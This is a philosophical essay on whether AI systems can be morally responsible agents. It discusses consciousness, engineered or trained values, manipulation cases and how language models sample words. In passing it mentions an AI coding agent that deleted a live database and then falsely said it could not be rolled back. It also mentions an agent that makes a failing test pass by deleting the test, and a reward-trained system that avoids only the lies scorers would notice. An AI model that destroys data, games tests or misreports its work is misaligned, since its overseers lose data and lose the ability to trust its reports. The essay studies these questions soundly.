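Raffaele Rodogno argues that using the concept of wrongness correctly requires understanding when certain emotions are warranted. According to Semler, he compares someone without moral emotions to a blind woman who has a device that identifies the frequency of the light from anything she touches. She can make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but she cannot grasp the connection between blue and calmness, because that depends on what blue looks like. Similarly, someone without moral emotions would miss part of what "wrong" means.

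### Acting without feeling

Semler asks whether each of the capacities a moral agent needs could exist without felt experience. She imagines a team that is trying to build a moral agent and can give it anything except consciousness. The argument is also part of her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), which Véliz and Alison Hills supervised.

To act rather than merely behave, a machine would need beliefs, desires and intentions that cause what it does. In Semler's example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and relies on this belief when she takes her passport to Zurich, but having the belief doesn't feel like anything. Desires are more difficult, because wanting something often has a feeling to it, as thirst does. But a person can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling anything in particular. On the most popular account, a desire is whatever combines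 with beliefs to produce action. Some philosophers define desire in terms of pleasure, but Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure cannot be the desire itself.

The argument is weak where it moves from Kaitlyn and Thea to a being that has no experiences at all. Both women are conscious, and perhaps their unfelt states count as beliefs and desires only because they belong to someone who also feels things. Thea wants the marker so she can write, and she wants to write so she can share what she knows. Semler grants that this chain might end in a feeling of fulfilment, but points out that Thea does not have that feeling when she wants the marker. A critic could answer that a being would not really want anything if none of its apparent wants led to anything that felt good or bad to it.

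I doubt this answer. A man who buys life insurance wants his children to be comfortable after he dies, when he will feel nothing. The feelings his desire leads to are his children's, and a machine could aim at those too.

### Pain from the outside

Toddlers can act intentionally, but Semler does not count them as moral agents because they lack moral concepts. For her, someone has a concept, roughly, if they can use it accurately and appropriately, which takes more than repeating the right words. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. A moral agent should probably also be able to tell moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, from conventions, such as the rule against wearing pyjamas to school.

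Many concepts do not seem to depend on particular experiences. Someone can know what sandpaper is without having touched it. Pain is the difficult case, so Semler distinguishes the concept people use for their own pain from the one they use for other people's. A machine with only the second concept could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. Semler admits that the machine would not fully have the concept, but says that nobody fully has any concept.

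This argument is too quick, because the machine may lack the most important part of knowing about pain. Someone who knew everything about banknotes except that you can buy things with them would be missing an essential fact. That person could still learn that banknotes are valuable by observing how people treat them, and the machine might know that pain is bad in the same way.

Still, observing how people respond to something can be enough to give us a reason to act. If a guest can't bear the sound of cutlery scraping on a plate, her host can see why he should stop making it, even if the sound has never bothered him and he doesn't know exactly what it is like for her. But he does know what it is like to be bothered by something, which a machine without consciousness would not.

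Semler thinks Rodogno's standard for having a concept is too high. She compares his blind woman with Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment. Mary knows all the physical facts about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether she learns anything when she first sees red, but they generally assume she already has the concept of red. The blind woman could also learn that blue makes people calm, and even how it does so.

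This reply answers the comparison better than it answers the theory behind it. If calling an act wrong means that it warrants an emotion such as guilt, someone who had never felt guilt might not be able to tell what warrants it. Similarly, someone who had never found anything funny could learn from other people's laughter which jokes are good, but might not be able to judge a new kind of joke. Semler says that whether a machine could use the concept of wrongness correctly without consciousness may be an open empirical question. If so, the best evidence would be how the machine judged cases unlike those it had learned from.

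### The pull of a reason

Semler thinks a machine that has never been afraid could still take into account the widow's fear of her son, since it could learn of that fear from the note. She accepts that feelings usually help people respond to moral reasons quickly and well, but not that they are necessary. People also make decisions by weighing considerations when they have no feelings either way, or when their feelings conflict. If we learned that feelings had played no part in a woman's moral decisions, but that her decisions had changed appropriately with the facts, we would not conclude that she was unresponsive to reasons.

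Feelings can also make people act wrongly. Semler cites Ronald Arkin's claim that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they would not feel fear or frustration. But a soldier who shoots a civilian in panic usually knows that killing civilians is wrong, and removing his fear would help him act on that knowledge. Véliz doubts that a machine without feelings could have that knowledge at all.

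Semler also has to say what the machine's reasons would be. In her example, an agent believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps. She says this agent acts for a moral reason. On Arpaly's account it may not deserve praise, because it was responding to the thought that helping is right and not to the stranger's need, which is what makes helping right. A better example would be an agent that helped because it wanted the stranger to be all right.

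Could anything without feelings want that? Semler first replies that if only feelings could motivate moral action, something like psychological egoism would be true. The hedonistic form of egoism is the view that people always act to maximise their own pleasure. Most philosophers reject it, since people sometimes act for someone else's sake or because the act is right. But Véliz can reject it too, because a feeling may move someone who isn't seeking pleasure. A woman who runs into the road to pull a child out of the way is not trying to get a pleasant feeling, but her fear for the child may still be what moves her.

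Semler also says that a nonconscious agent could want other people to be well off. It might even be less selfish than we are, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying its selfish desires. This is a better reply, but it works only if a desire is defined by what it does and not by how it feels. Much of the disagreement with Véliz is about whether that is true, and neither has an argument that the other would have to accept.

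### Six abilities

An agent might follow a moral rulebook without understanding why the rules are there. Semler therefore counts moral understanding as a separate capacity, and uses Hills's full list, published in 2009, of the abilities it involves. Suppose it was wrong for Tom to read his sister's diary because she had trusted him not to. Someone who understands why it was wrong can:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it was wrong;
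2. explain why it was wrong in their own words;
3. conclude that it was wrong, or probably wrong, from the fact that she had trusted him;
4. draw a similar conclusion from similar facts, for example about a colleague's private letters;
5. give the right explanation when told that reading the diary was wrong;
6. give the right explanation when told that reading the letters was wrong.

Semler says that none of these abilities requires consciousness, because they are all abilities to reason and to apply concepts in new situations. This is plausible, but the argument then depends heavily on whether the list is a good account of moral understanding. A critic could say that it describes what understanding enables people to do, not what understanding is. Paulina Sliwa, for example, argues that people can know that something is wrong without being able to explain why, and that feelings help them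 understand more fully what makes it wrong. Sliwa also thinks there are other ways to gain moral understanding, so Semler can reply that a nonconscious agent's understanding would be less rich but still sufficient.

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, gives a different reason to think the list is too short. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma and will probably die unless the doctors make a special effort. If his father dies, the organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that can replicate the advice of a panel of ethics experts, does what it suggests, and sleeps well. Using an app to work out compound interest would be fine, but Sparrow thinks Adam has been shallow. In his view, a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person, and the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of whoever makes it. The app might have all six abilities and still lack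 such a life. But a machine that became conscious yesterday would hardly have one either, so Sparrow's argument does not support the consciousness requirement.

Semler also argues that people understand the moral importance of many things they have never experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one. Mel has been sad, but that does not show her what depression is like, and a depressed friend might reasonably object if she said it did. We know even less about what it is like to be an octopus, but we can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer.

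However, all the people in these examples have felt something, and Véliz requires only some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Mel's sadness may not be enough for her to understand depression, but it doesn't follow that she could understand it if she had never felt anything. Similarly, we know what suffering is even though we don't know what it is like for an octopus. Semler recognises this problem. She says that nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that such understanding is possible is partly speculative. She thinks her opponents still have to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why having felt some pain would help anyone to understand the rest of morality.

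The second demand seems to me harder to meet. It may be wrong to break a promise to a dead friend, or to read the diary of someone who never finds out, even though nobody feels pain as a result. It is not clear how knowing what pain feels like would help someone understand why these acts are wrong.

### Psychopaths

Psychopaths are the nearest real example of people who can reason well but lack moral feelings. They can report what others consider right and wrong, but show no real guilt or sympathy. Véliz mentions them in reply to the objection that algorithms lack moral agency only because they are not yet intelligent enough. Some psychopaths have a higher IQ than most people, but she agrees with Neil Levy that they are not full moral agents, because they do not appreciate moral reasons as moral reasons and are not responsible for being the way they are.

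Elisa Aaltola argues more specifically that moral agency requires affective empathy, which is sharing what someone else feels. She distinguishes this from cognitive empathy, which is being able to represent what someone else feels. She bases her argument on a comparison of psychopaths and autistic people. According to the research she relies on, psychopaths have a lot of cognitive empathy and little affective empathy, while autistic people show the opposite pattern.

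Semler suggests two other explanations. Psychopaths may fully understand what is wrong and do it anyway, in which case they are moral agents, but bad ones. Or they may fail to be moral agents because they have wider problems governing their own behaviour. A psychopath who regularly ruins plans he cares about may have trouble with reasons in general, not only moral ones.

Psychopaths are conscious, so they cannot show directly what a being without consciousness would lack. Véliz accepts this, and says that consciousness is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency. If psychopaths are not to blame because they lack moral emotions, then a machine that felt nothing would not be to blame either. But if psychopaths are to blame, it follows only that an agent can be blameworthy without feeling guilt or sympathy. The agent might still need to know what pain is like, and psychopaths do know that,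 although Véliz notes that the more callous ones tend to tolerate pain better. The comparison could therefore support the consciousness requirement but not refute it, and Semler's alternative explanations make even that support uncertain.

### The zombie's apology

Semler uses the zombie to argue for the opposite conclusion from Véliz's. Suppose the zombie has hurt someone. It knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. It lacks only the knowledge of what being hurt feels like, and Semler does not see why this should stop us from holding it responsible.

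A philosophical zombie behaves exactly as a person would but has no conscious experience, so if it apologized by saying that it felt terrible, that would be false. The false claim might make us doubt the rest of the apology. A better test of whether responsibility requires consciousness is a machine that claims no feelings and says only that it should not have done what it did, and why. It is less obvious that this machine's apology would be empty.

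Zombies may also be impossible. Some philosophers think that anything organised exactly like a human brain would have experiences. If they are right, a machine that copied the brain's whole organisation would be conscious, and the consciousness requirement would not exclude it. The requirement could still exclude a machine that had the capacities Semler lists but worked quite differently.

Gudmunsen (2023) argues in *Artificial Moral Agency* that consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency, because people ordinarily recognise moral agents competently without knowing whether anyone else is conscious. One objection is that we may reasonably think we do know that other people are conscious. Another is that a concept can have conditions that its users are unable to check. For example, people could recognise gold long before they knew about atomic numbers, but a substance that looked like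 gold still had to have the right atomic number to be gold.

Gudmunsen responds by limiting the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much less certain. But this makes it harder to claim that people are competent judges, because they have had a lot of practice deciding which humans to hold responsible but almost none with anything else.

Some people will say that a being like the zombie is not a true moral agent. Semler replies that it can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, which is what she means by a moral agent. She adds that if only conscious intentional actions made someone a genuine source of moral action, the many things people do without being conscious of them might not count. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because her opponent can require only that a moral agent be capable of conscious action. That requirement would exclude the zombie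 but not an absent-minded driver, and Semler herself distinguishes between having a capacity and exercising it.

Véliz also concedes that her argument will not persuade people whose theories of responsibility give emotions a central role, as Strawson's does. She thinks a zombie can have neither the good will nor the ill will that gratitude and resentment respond to, because it feels nothing. But good will may consist in how much weight someone gives to other people's interests. A colleague who takes on your work while you are ill shows good will even if he is mostly bored doing it.

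No direct published reply to Semler seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), which asks whether an AI system could have a morality of its own, explicitly leaves open whether full moral responsibility requires consciousness. Semler says that even if she has not refuted the requirement, she has shifted the burden of proof to those who defend it. They need to explain what consciousness contributes to responsibility. It isn't enough that every undisputed moral agent is conscious, because these agents also share features that are irrelevant to responsibility, such as having a liver. Véliz's best explanation is that nothing can matter to a being that does not feel.

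### Duties without rights

Philosophers usually assume that every moral agent is also a moral patient. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as the normal understanding, and Véliz accepts it in a footnote. But Semler points out that if moral patients must be conscious and moral agents need not be, there could be moral agents that are not moral patients.

A robot nurse might then have duties to its patients even though they had none to it. If it promised a patient that it would come back at six and didn't, for no good reason, it would wrong her. If she promised to switch it back on in the morning and didn't, she would not wrong the robot, though she might wrong the other patients.

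But many philosophers doubt that moral patients must be conscious. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes theories on which a being could be a moral patient because it has desires, is an agent, or is access conscious. *Artificial Persons* (2026) surveys similar views, including Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument that certain AI systems may have well-being even if they lack phenomenal consciousness.

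Theories that equate well-being with getting what one wants make it harder to combine Semler's conclusion with the idea that we would owe such a machine nothing. To show that the machine can act, she has to say that it really has desires, although it feels nothing. If it does, people can frustrate those desires, which on these theories would be bad for the machine. We could deny this by saying that frustrating a desire matters only if it feels bad, but then we would be accepting that feelings matter for moral patients in a way that Semler says they do not matter for agents.

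Semler's thesis takes no position on how agency and patiency are related. But in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)* (2025) she argues that even if nonconscious machines became moral agents, their differences from us in moral status and feeling would give us grounds for requiring humans to make certain decisions. Sentencing might be one such decision. A human judge could be wrongly imprisoned herself and can imagine dreading it. A machine might understand the reasons for and against a sentence just as well, but it could never suffer the punishment it imposed.

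## Can something built and trained by others own its actions?

Suppose engineers built a robot with every ability that philosophers have required for moral responsibility. It understands moral reasons, can examine its own values, and even has feelings. Hakli and Mäkelä think it still might not be responsible for what it does, because of how it got these abilities. They think that being given a character by engineers is closer to brainwashing than to growing up.

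Hakli and Mäkelä accept that causes may fix human character too, and that people can be responsible anyway. They say responsibility depends on the kind of cause. In 2016 they used this mainly to explain the common intuition that robots are not moral agents. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2019) goes further and argues that products of engineering cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires.

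### Ann and Beth

Their model is a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about many other things, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, and when persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann and enjoys it as much. When she reflects on her new life, she approves of it.

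The two women now have the same values and reflect on them in the same way, but Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous. If he is right, the difference must lie in their pasts. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen lists Mele, Fischer and Ravizza among the philosophers who think autonomy requires a past free of certain kinds of manipulation.

A newly built robot differs from Beth because it had no earlier values for anyone to erase. But Mele also has a test that covers this case. Roughly, a value is compelled if the agent cannot get rid of it and did not arrange for it to be permanent. If a devil created a woman with values she could never shed, those values would be compelled even though the devil had not overridden any earlier ones.

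Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in this woman's position. A robot can learn things its designers never put in, but without some initial goal it would have no motivation to do anything, including learn. In reinforcement learning, this goal is a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behaviour. The engineers choose the formula, the robot seems unable to get rid of it, and it guides everything the robot learns later. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that this undermines the robot's responsibility for whatever it does as a result.

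But people have values like this too. Nobody chooses to dislike pain, and most parents couldn't stop loving their children if they tried. A father who jumps into a river to save his daughter deserves praise even if he could never stop loving her. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that evolution gave him that love, not an engineer, but they also say that the source of the compulsion need not be an agent. In that case evolution can compel values too, and much of what people do comes from compelled values. If they instead said that the source must be an agent, they would have to explain why an agent's involvement matters.

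A reward function also isn't obviously something the machine wants. A dog trainer may use a chart to decide when to hand out biscuits, but the dog doesn't want to satisfy the chart. When developers train a language model by reward, they use the scores to adjust the model, and they usually stop scoring before the public starts using it. The model keeps the dispositions that training produced. Machines may differ in whether they can revise these dispositions.

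### Diana's plan

Another of Mele's cases is closer to building a machine. A goddess called Diana lives in a universe where earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. Mele doesn't specify the event, so suppose it is the burning of a barn. Diana knows the laws and the exact state of the universe, and she works out from them that if she assembles a particular zygote, atom by atom, in a woman called Mary, it will grow into a man who burns down the barn on the right day. She assembles it, and Mary has a son, Ernie.

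Nobody interferes with Ernie after that. He grows up with excellent self-control and thinks carefully about what he does. Thirty years later he considers the reasons for and against burning the barn, decides that burning it would be best, and does it. In a second version, Diana plans everything Ernie will ever do, not only the fire.

Many people feel that Ernie is not to blame, because he is carrying out Diana's plan. But his zygote differs from anyone else's only in who put it together. If they are right about Ernie and that difference doesn't matter, then nobody in his universe is responsible for anything, and compatibilism is false.

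Derk Pereboom argues for the same conclusion with four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain as he makes the decision. In the second, they program him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his family and community train him to reason that way when he is too young to resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a universe where everything has causes. According to IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, his decision meets the usual compatibilist conditions in all four cases. Pereboom thinks Plum is not responsible in the first case, and that no later case differs enough to make him responsible.

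A machine would belong somewhere in the middle of this series. Writing a goal into a program resembles the second case, and training a system by reward resembles the third. A compatibilist who wants to excuse the machine has to find a difference between these cases and the last one.

Fischer thinks the important difference comes earlier, between the first case and the second. When the neuroscientists interfere with Plum's decision as he makes it, the process that produces the decision is not his own. When they program him at birth, they determine how he will reason, but it is still his reasoning, and he has never had any other. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, also treats the first case differently, but he argues that direct manipulation changes what the process is, so that it no longer counts as an exercise of agency at all. The equivalent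 for a machine would be an engineer steering it while it was deciding, rather than building it and then leaving it alone.

In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer also considers a version of Ernie's story in which human parents, John and Mary, conceive him intending that he will do a certain thing thirty years later. Their intention seems irrelevant to whether he is to blame for doing it. Unlike John and Mary, Diana can be certain that her plan will work, but Ernie deliberates in the same way in both stories. According to Gudmunsen, Mele himself has suggested that compatibilists should see no significant difference between Ernie's zygote and an ordinary one in a deterministic universe. This suggestion is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, who are compatibilists and rely on Mele.

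Kristin Mickelson suggests that Ernie's real problem is luck. He did not create himself, so he had no control over what sort of person he would be. But nobody creates themselves. If this is why Ernie isn't free, then no human is free either, whether or not earlier events determine what people do. Machines would then be no worse off than we are.

### The source of an action

Gudmunsen tries to excuse Ernie without excusing everyone, using Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's idea that the causal source of an action is whatever has the strongest and most reliable connection with it. Whether you go home usually depends on whether you decide to. A friend's request or a flat tyre might also affect whether you go, but less reliably. Your decision is therefore the causal source of your going home. The causal source of Ernie's fire, however, is what Diana did.

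Gudmunsen adds that only another agent can undermine someone's autonomy in this way. A pothole may be the main cause of a crash without excusing a distracted driver. Parents do not undermine their child's autonomy by conceiving it, because random and evolutionary processes determine its genes. But engineers usually are the causal source of what their machines do. Gudmunsen thinks this is true of every existing AI system, including those produced by ordinary machine learning. A machine might escape the problem if it evolved in a way its designers did not control. Gudmunsen now argues in *Designing responsible agents* (2025) that designed agents can be responsible on all the mainstream theories, though some theories put tighter limits on their design.

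It is hard to see why a change of values should undermine autonomy only when an agent causes it. Mele imagines that Beth passes through an electrical field that happens to change her values exactly as the brainwashers did. Gudmunsen accepts that this Beth is autonomous, since nobody arranged the field. But she has lost her old values just as completely, and she had no more say in it. Without the dean who ordered the brainwashing, we have no one to be angry with, but her new values are no more her own.

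Gudmunsen may also be wrong about machine learning. The loan system refused the widow because of the note about her son. If its developers never thought about sons, knowing what they were trying to build would help us predict that decision less than knowing how the system weighs what it reads. By Deery and Nahmias's test, the system's own processing then looks like the source of the refusal. Gudmunsen could reply that developers with other aims would have built a system that behaved differently, but parents with other values would also have raised a different child.

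A machine doesn't own its behaviour just because its developers failed to foresee it. Hakli and Mäkelä say that programmers are often surprised by what their programs do after the learning phase. Someone who throws a die may also be surprised by the result, but the die isn't responsible for it. If a trained system has a disposition that nobody wrote, its developers lacked control over that disposition, but this doesn't show that the system had control. Before calling the disposition the system's own, we would want to know whether the system could recognise a reason against acting that way and change.

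### Taking responsibility

Fischer and Ravizza add a historical condition of their own. A person's way of deciding could respond to reasons even if a hypnotist had installed it. They say it is the person's own only if he has also taken responsibility for it, which people normally do as they grow up.

Suppose a boy throws a ball indoors and breaks a lamp. He learns that his choices affect the world. His parents are cross with him, and he comes to see that this is a fair response to some of the things he does. To take responsibility, he must also hold these beliefs because of appropriate evidence, not because someone implanted them. Once he has taken responsibility for acting on ordinary deliberation, he is also responsible for what he later does in that way, without repeating the process for every decision.

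Saying "I take responsibility" is neither necessary nor sufficient for taking it. The Replit agent's confession sounds like an expression of the first two beliefs, but it is weak evidence that the agent held them. The evidence requirement is meant to exclude a view of oneself that someone else simply implanted.

To take responsibility, a machine would have to keep track of what it did and what happened next, and work out which results depended on its choices. It would also have to tell fair complaints from unfair ones. We could test this by blaming a coding agent for a deletion that the logs show another program made. If it apologised as abjectly as it would for its own mistake, its view of itself would not be based on the evidence. A better agent would point to the logs. After a deletion it did cause, it would take more care with similar commands without being reminded.

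On Fischer and Ravizza's account, an agent is a fair target of blame only if it believes it is one. Children come to believe this about themselves partly because adults treat them as responsible, often slightly before they are. People mostly treat machines as things to fix, so a machine that looked honestly at how people treated it might conclude that it was not a fair target of blame, and the account implies it would then be right. The same goes for a student who reads some philosophy and sincerely decides that nobody is responsible for anything, yet it would be strange if he could escape blame so easily. Taking responsibility may therefore be better understood as evidence that someone's way of deciding is their own than as a requirement for it.

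### Purposes from other people

Deborah Johnson thinks it is a mistake to consider the machine by itself. Her argument in *Computer Systems* (2011), a reprint of an article from 2006, uses a standard account of action with five conditions. There must be an agent with mental states, including an intention to act. The agent must do something outwardly, and the mental states must cause it. The action must have an effect, and the effect must be on someone who can be helped or harmed. A computer that turns off a life-support machine meets the last four conditions. But Johnson denies that computers have mental states. Even if they did, she says, they would not have intentions to act, because those arise from an agent's freedom.

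A compatibilist will ask what Johnson means by freedom. If the point is only that computers behave from necessity once people have made them, it repeats the objection about causes, which compatibilists reject.

Johnson's more distinctive claim is that computer systems have intentionality, or directedness, which comes from their designers and users. Unlike a falling rock, a computer system has a purpose, because people design it for some purpose and other people use it for theirs. In this sense even a speed bump is directed at slowing down cars, although it has no desires. She calls computer systems moral entities but not moral agents, and thinks we should evaluate the designer, the artifact and the user together.

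In the Replit case, we would ask why the company let the agent reach live data, what Lemkin set it to do, and how it worked. These are good questions, but we could ask them even if we thought the agent was also to blame. Johnson also says that computers will always be products of human decisions, however independently they come to behave. Children are often products of human decisions too, and they learn to speak from other people. If she answered that children are not artifacts, she would still need to explain why being an artifact prevents something from having its own purposes as well as the ones people gave it.

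Holding a machine responsible need not let its maker off, though some people may resist the idea because they fear it would. A father who teaches his son to pick pockets is to blame for the thefts that follow. Once the son is old enough to know better, he is to blame too, but his father is no less to blame. The son's training may still make him less blameworthy. Robyn Repko Waller, in an account of manipulation that Gudmunsen quotes, says that someone manipulated into doing something deserves less blame than she otherwise would, not that she deserves none.

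But the son can share the blame only because he can deserve it. Some philosophers have suggested that a robot that is not fully a moral agent could still be partly responsible as a member of a team with humans. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either. This seems right, because if the father had trained a dog to snatch purses, the dog would not share the blame.

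### A rule, a reward and an upbringing

Suppose a company wants its customer service system not to lie about refunds. A programmer could write a rule that lets the system state only the refund amount in the database. The programmer has then made the decision, and the system does not need to understand what lying is.

The company could instead train the system by reward. People score sample answers, and the training process makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody writes the resulting disposition. The system may have learned not to deceive customers, or only to avoid lies that the scorers would notice.

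Parents who want their daughter to be honest also use rewards and punishments, but they give her reasons as well, and she can dispute those reasons. If her mother tells a neighbour that she loves an ugly scarf, the daughter can ask why that wasn't a lie. She may grow up to be stricter about honesty than her mother, or less strict.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2015) says that parents' will shapes a child only a little, their culture shapes it more, and their animal inheritance shapes it more still. She thinks this inheritance makes children like us. A language model also gets much of what it says from a culture, through its training text, and not from the will of the company that trains it. But it has no animal inheritance of its own. This difference is a good reason to expect a child to share our feelings and a machine not to, but a weaker reason to think that only the child's actions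 are its own, since the child did not choose its inheritance either.

The daughter's ability to question what she was taught matters more. She can come to think that something her parents taught her is wrong, for reasons they never gave her, and live differently. If a trained system could do the same, it would be hard to excuse it just because a company had trained it. Likewise, natural origins would be a poor reason to blame a child who grew up entirely unable to question what she had learned. A system that can only apply the programmer's rule cannot question it. Training by reward might produce a system that can question what it has learned, or one that only looks as if it can.

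A company can also retrain its system whenever it likes, a power parents don't have over a grown daughter. Having this power doesn't make the system's actions any less its own, just as the locked door in Locke's example didn't make staying any less the man's own choice, but using the power might. Suppose the bank decides its system turns away too many frightened widows, and retrains it until it approves their loans. If the system had values of its own before, the bank has now done to it what the dean did to Beth. Beth's case therefore fits retraining better than a machine's first training, when there were no values to override. We would have good reason to blame the bank for the next widow's loan, even if we would have praised the machine for refusing one before.

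## Do today's language models and AI agents meet the conditions?

The bank could override its system's values only if the system had some. Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, thinks that language models cannot commit themselves to anything, so they cannot be morally responsible however good their answers look. His argument in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* has four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
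2. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Being an agent of this kind is all that free will amounts to, as far as responsibility is concerned.
4. Language models have no such thoughts and cannot regard their actions as their own.

Someone who deliberately deceives a friend has committed himself to a course of action and can later defend or disown the lie, while someone who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure has made no such commitment. Keshet does not think freedom requires uncaused choices, so a compatibilist could accept his first three premises. Whether the fourth is true depends on how language models work.

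### From probabilities to words

Suppose the bank's loan system has processed the widow's file and generated "The bank should". It then scores every word that could come next (real systems score pieces of words, but the method is the same). This example considers only three words, "refuse" with a score of 2.0, "approve" with 1.3 and "delay" with 0.2. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 3.67 and 1.22, and divides each result by their total, 12.28. "Refuse" gets about 60%, "approve" 30% and "delay" 10%.

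The program then picks a word. It can always take the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. Or it can sample by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and writing "refuse" if the number is below 0.6, "approve" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "delay" if it is higher. It adds the word to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one. Engineers can make the draw more or less random by first dividing the scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "refuse" to about 78%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 47%.

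The same file can therefore get different answers on different days. Keshet denies that this variation is a choice, though it might look like the ability to do otherwise. Randomness makes an output harder to predict, but the system does not endorse "refuse" just because the random number was 0.41. He is right, and Bringsjord made much the same point about adding a random factor to a robot's program.

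But a defender of machine responsibility can focus on why "refuse" got 60%, without having to find a choice in the random draw. Greedy decoding doesn't even use a draw. If deleting the note about the son would have given "approve" 95%, then the note changed the probabilities before the program drew any number. Similarly, a doctor running a trial may let a coin decide which of two treatments a patient gets, but she had medical reasons for choosing those two treatments.

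So Keshet also has to show that calculating the scores is not a response to reasons. He points out that training rewards a model for predicting the next word of human text, not for understanding it or for saying what is true. He adds that the model generates no text of its own during training, because it always predicts from words that a person wrote. This fairly describes the first stage of training, but developers usually go on to train the model by reward. In that later stage, the model produces its own answers, which people or other programs score. A system in use today is therefore not just a predictor of text, though a sceptic can say that producing answers that score well is no closer to having reasons.

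### Does prediction exclude reasons?

The same behaviour can have both a low-level description, in terms of particles or probabilities, and a higher-level one, in terms of reasons. A neuroscientist could in principle describe a bank manager's brain as charged particles crossing cell membranes, without mentioning the widow, and the manager could still have had a reason for refusing her the loan. Keshet accepts that thoughts may be physical processes, so he cannot object to describing a language model in terms of reasons merely because a low-level description exists. To reject the higher-level description, he needs to say what the brain has that the model lacks.

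His answer is a connection to the world. A model that has learned only from text relates words to other words, and he thinks it cannot get from there to what the words are about. But learning to predict can produce more than habits with words. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Without being given a picture of the board, the model developed an internal record of where the pieces were, and when the researchers altered this record, its moves changed.

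Freire and colleagues are still sceptical. They find no strong evidence that current systems really have thoughts about things, and they point out that a researcher may be able to read some information off a model's internal states even if the model makes no robust use of it. The Othello model did use its record, since changing the record changed its play. But Othello has a small board and fixed rules, which makes it very different from a loan to a frightened woman.

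Keshet extends his argument to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Some methods generate several answers and keep the most common one. He says this is not the same as treating the answers as competing reasons and choosing one. He seems right about the counting, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at each answer. This suggests that we can't tell whether a model has reasons just from the fact that it works by prediction. To find out, we would have to change the reasons and see how the model responds.

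### Mistakes and malfunctions

Keshet's deeper objection is about where meaning comes from. When a woman looks out of the window and thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought is about the dog however anyone else interprets it, and if the yard is empty, she is mistaken. Philosophers call this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. The reading's intentionality is derived, and Keshet thinks the same is true of everything a language model writes.

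The best-known illustration is Searle's Chinese room, where the man's messages mean something only to the people outside. Friedman and Kahn used it in 1992 to support a conclusion about computers in general. Keshet's claim covers only systems that learn to predict text and then sample from it.

The Chinese room is an odd way to judge today's systems, because the argument applies however good the rulebook is. If the argument works, a program from 1992 and a program from 2026 lack understanding for the same reason, and testing the newer one on moral questions is pointless. If it fails, perhaps because the whole room understands Chinese, it gives us no reason to doubt that either program understands.

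A thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, which Freire and colleagues retell, is more useful because it shows what would go wrong. A very clever octopus listens in on the messages between two people stranded on separate islands and learns to predict them well enough to impersonate one of the pair. It gives itself away only when a good reply depends on connecting the words to things it has never been able to observe.

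A coding agent has more contact with the world than the octopus does. It can write a command, run it, and read the error message, so it has some contact with the files its words are about, though no comparable contact with widows. Keshet argues that even models that also take in images and sound still rely too heavily on text and often describe things that are not there. This seems to show that their contact with the world is poor, not that they have none.

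Keshet's thermometer example also suggests testing whether a system's states guide its own actions. The Replit agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. Suppose it had then spent an hour trying to rebuild the records from old log files. Its false statement would match a state that was guiding its work, so calling the agent mistaken would no longer depend on how Lemkin read the sentence. Keshet could reply that the agent's states still meant nothing to it. If he means that it felt nothing, the dispute is again about consciousness. If he means that it made no use of those states, its attempt to rebuild the records would be evidence that it did.

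### Free will as an explanation

Frank Martela in 2025, and Christian List in recent work, have argued that AI systems can have free will or agency in a functional sense. On this kind of view, whether a system has free will or agency depends on whether we need to mention its goals and options to explain what it does.

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass. It could repair the program or delete the test. Anyone who knows its goal can predict that it will do one or the other, which nobody could do in practice by working through the probabilities word by word. A clear instruction not to touch the tests should make the repair more likely. If free will requires only intentions, options and control, the agent seems to have a little of it.

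Keshet replies that finding a useful way to predict a system does not show us anything about what it really has. This is the old disagreement over Dennett's intentional stance, and today's agents do not settle it. But responsibility requires more than free will. An agent that chose freely between repairing the program and deleting the test might not know that cheating is wrong.

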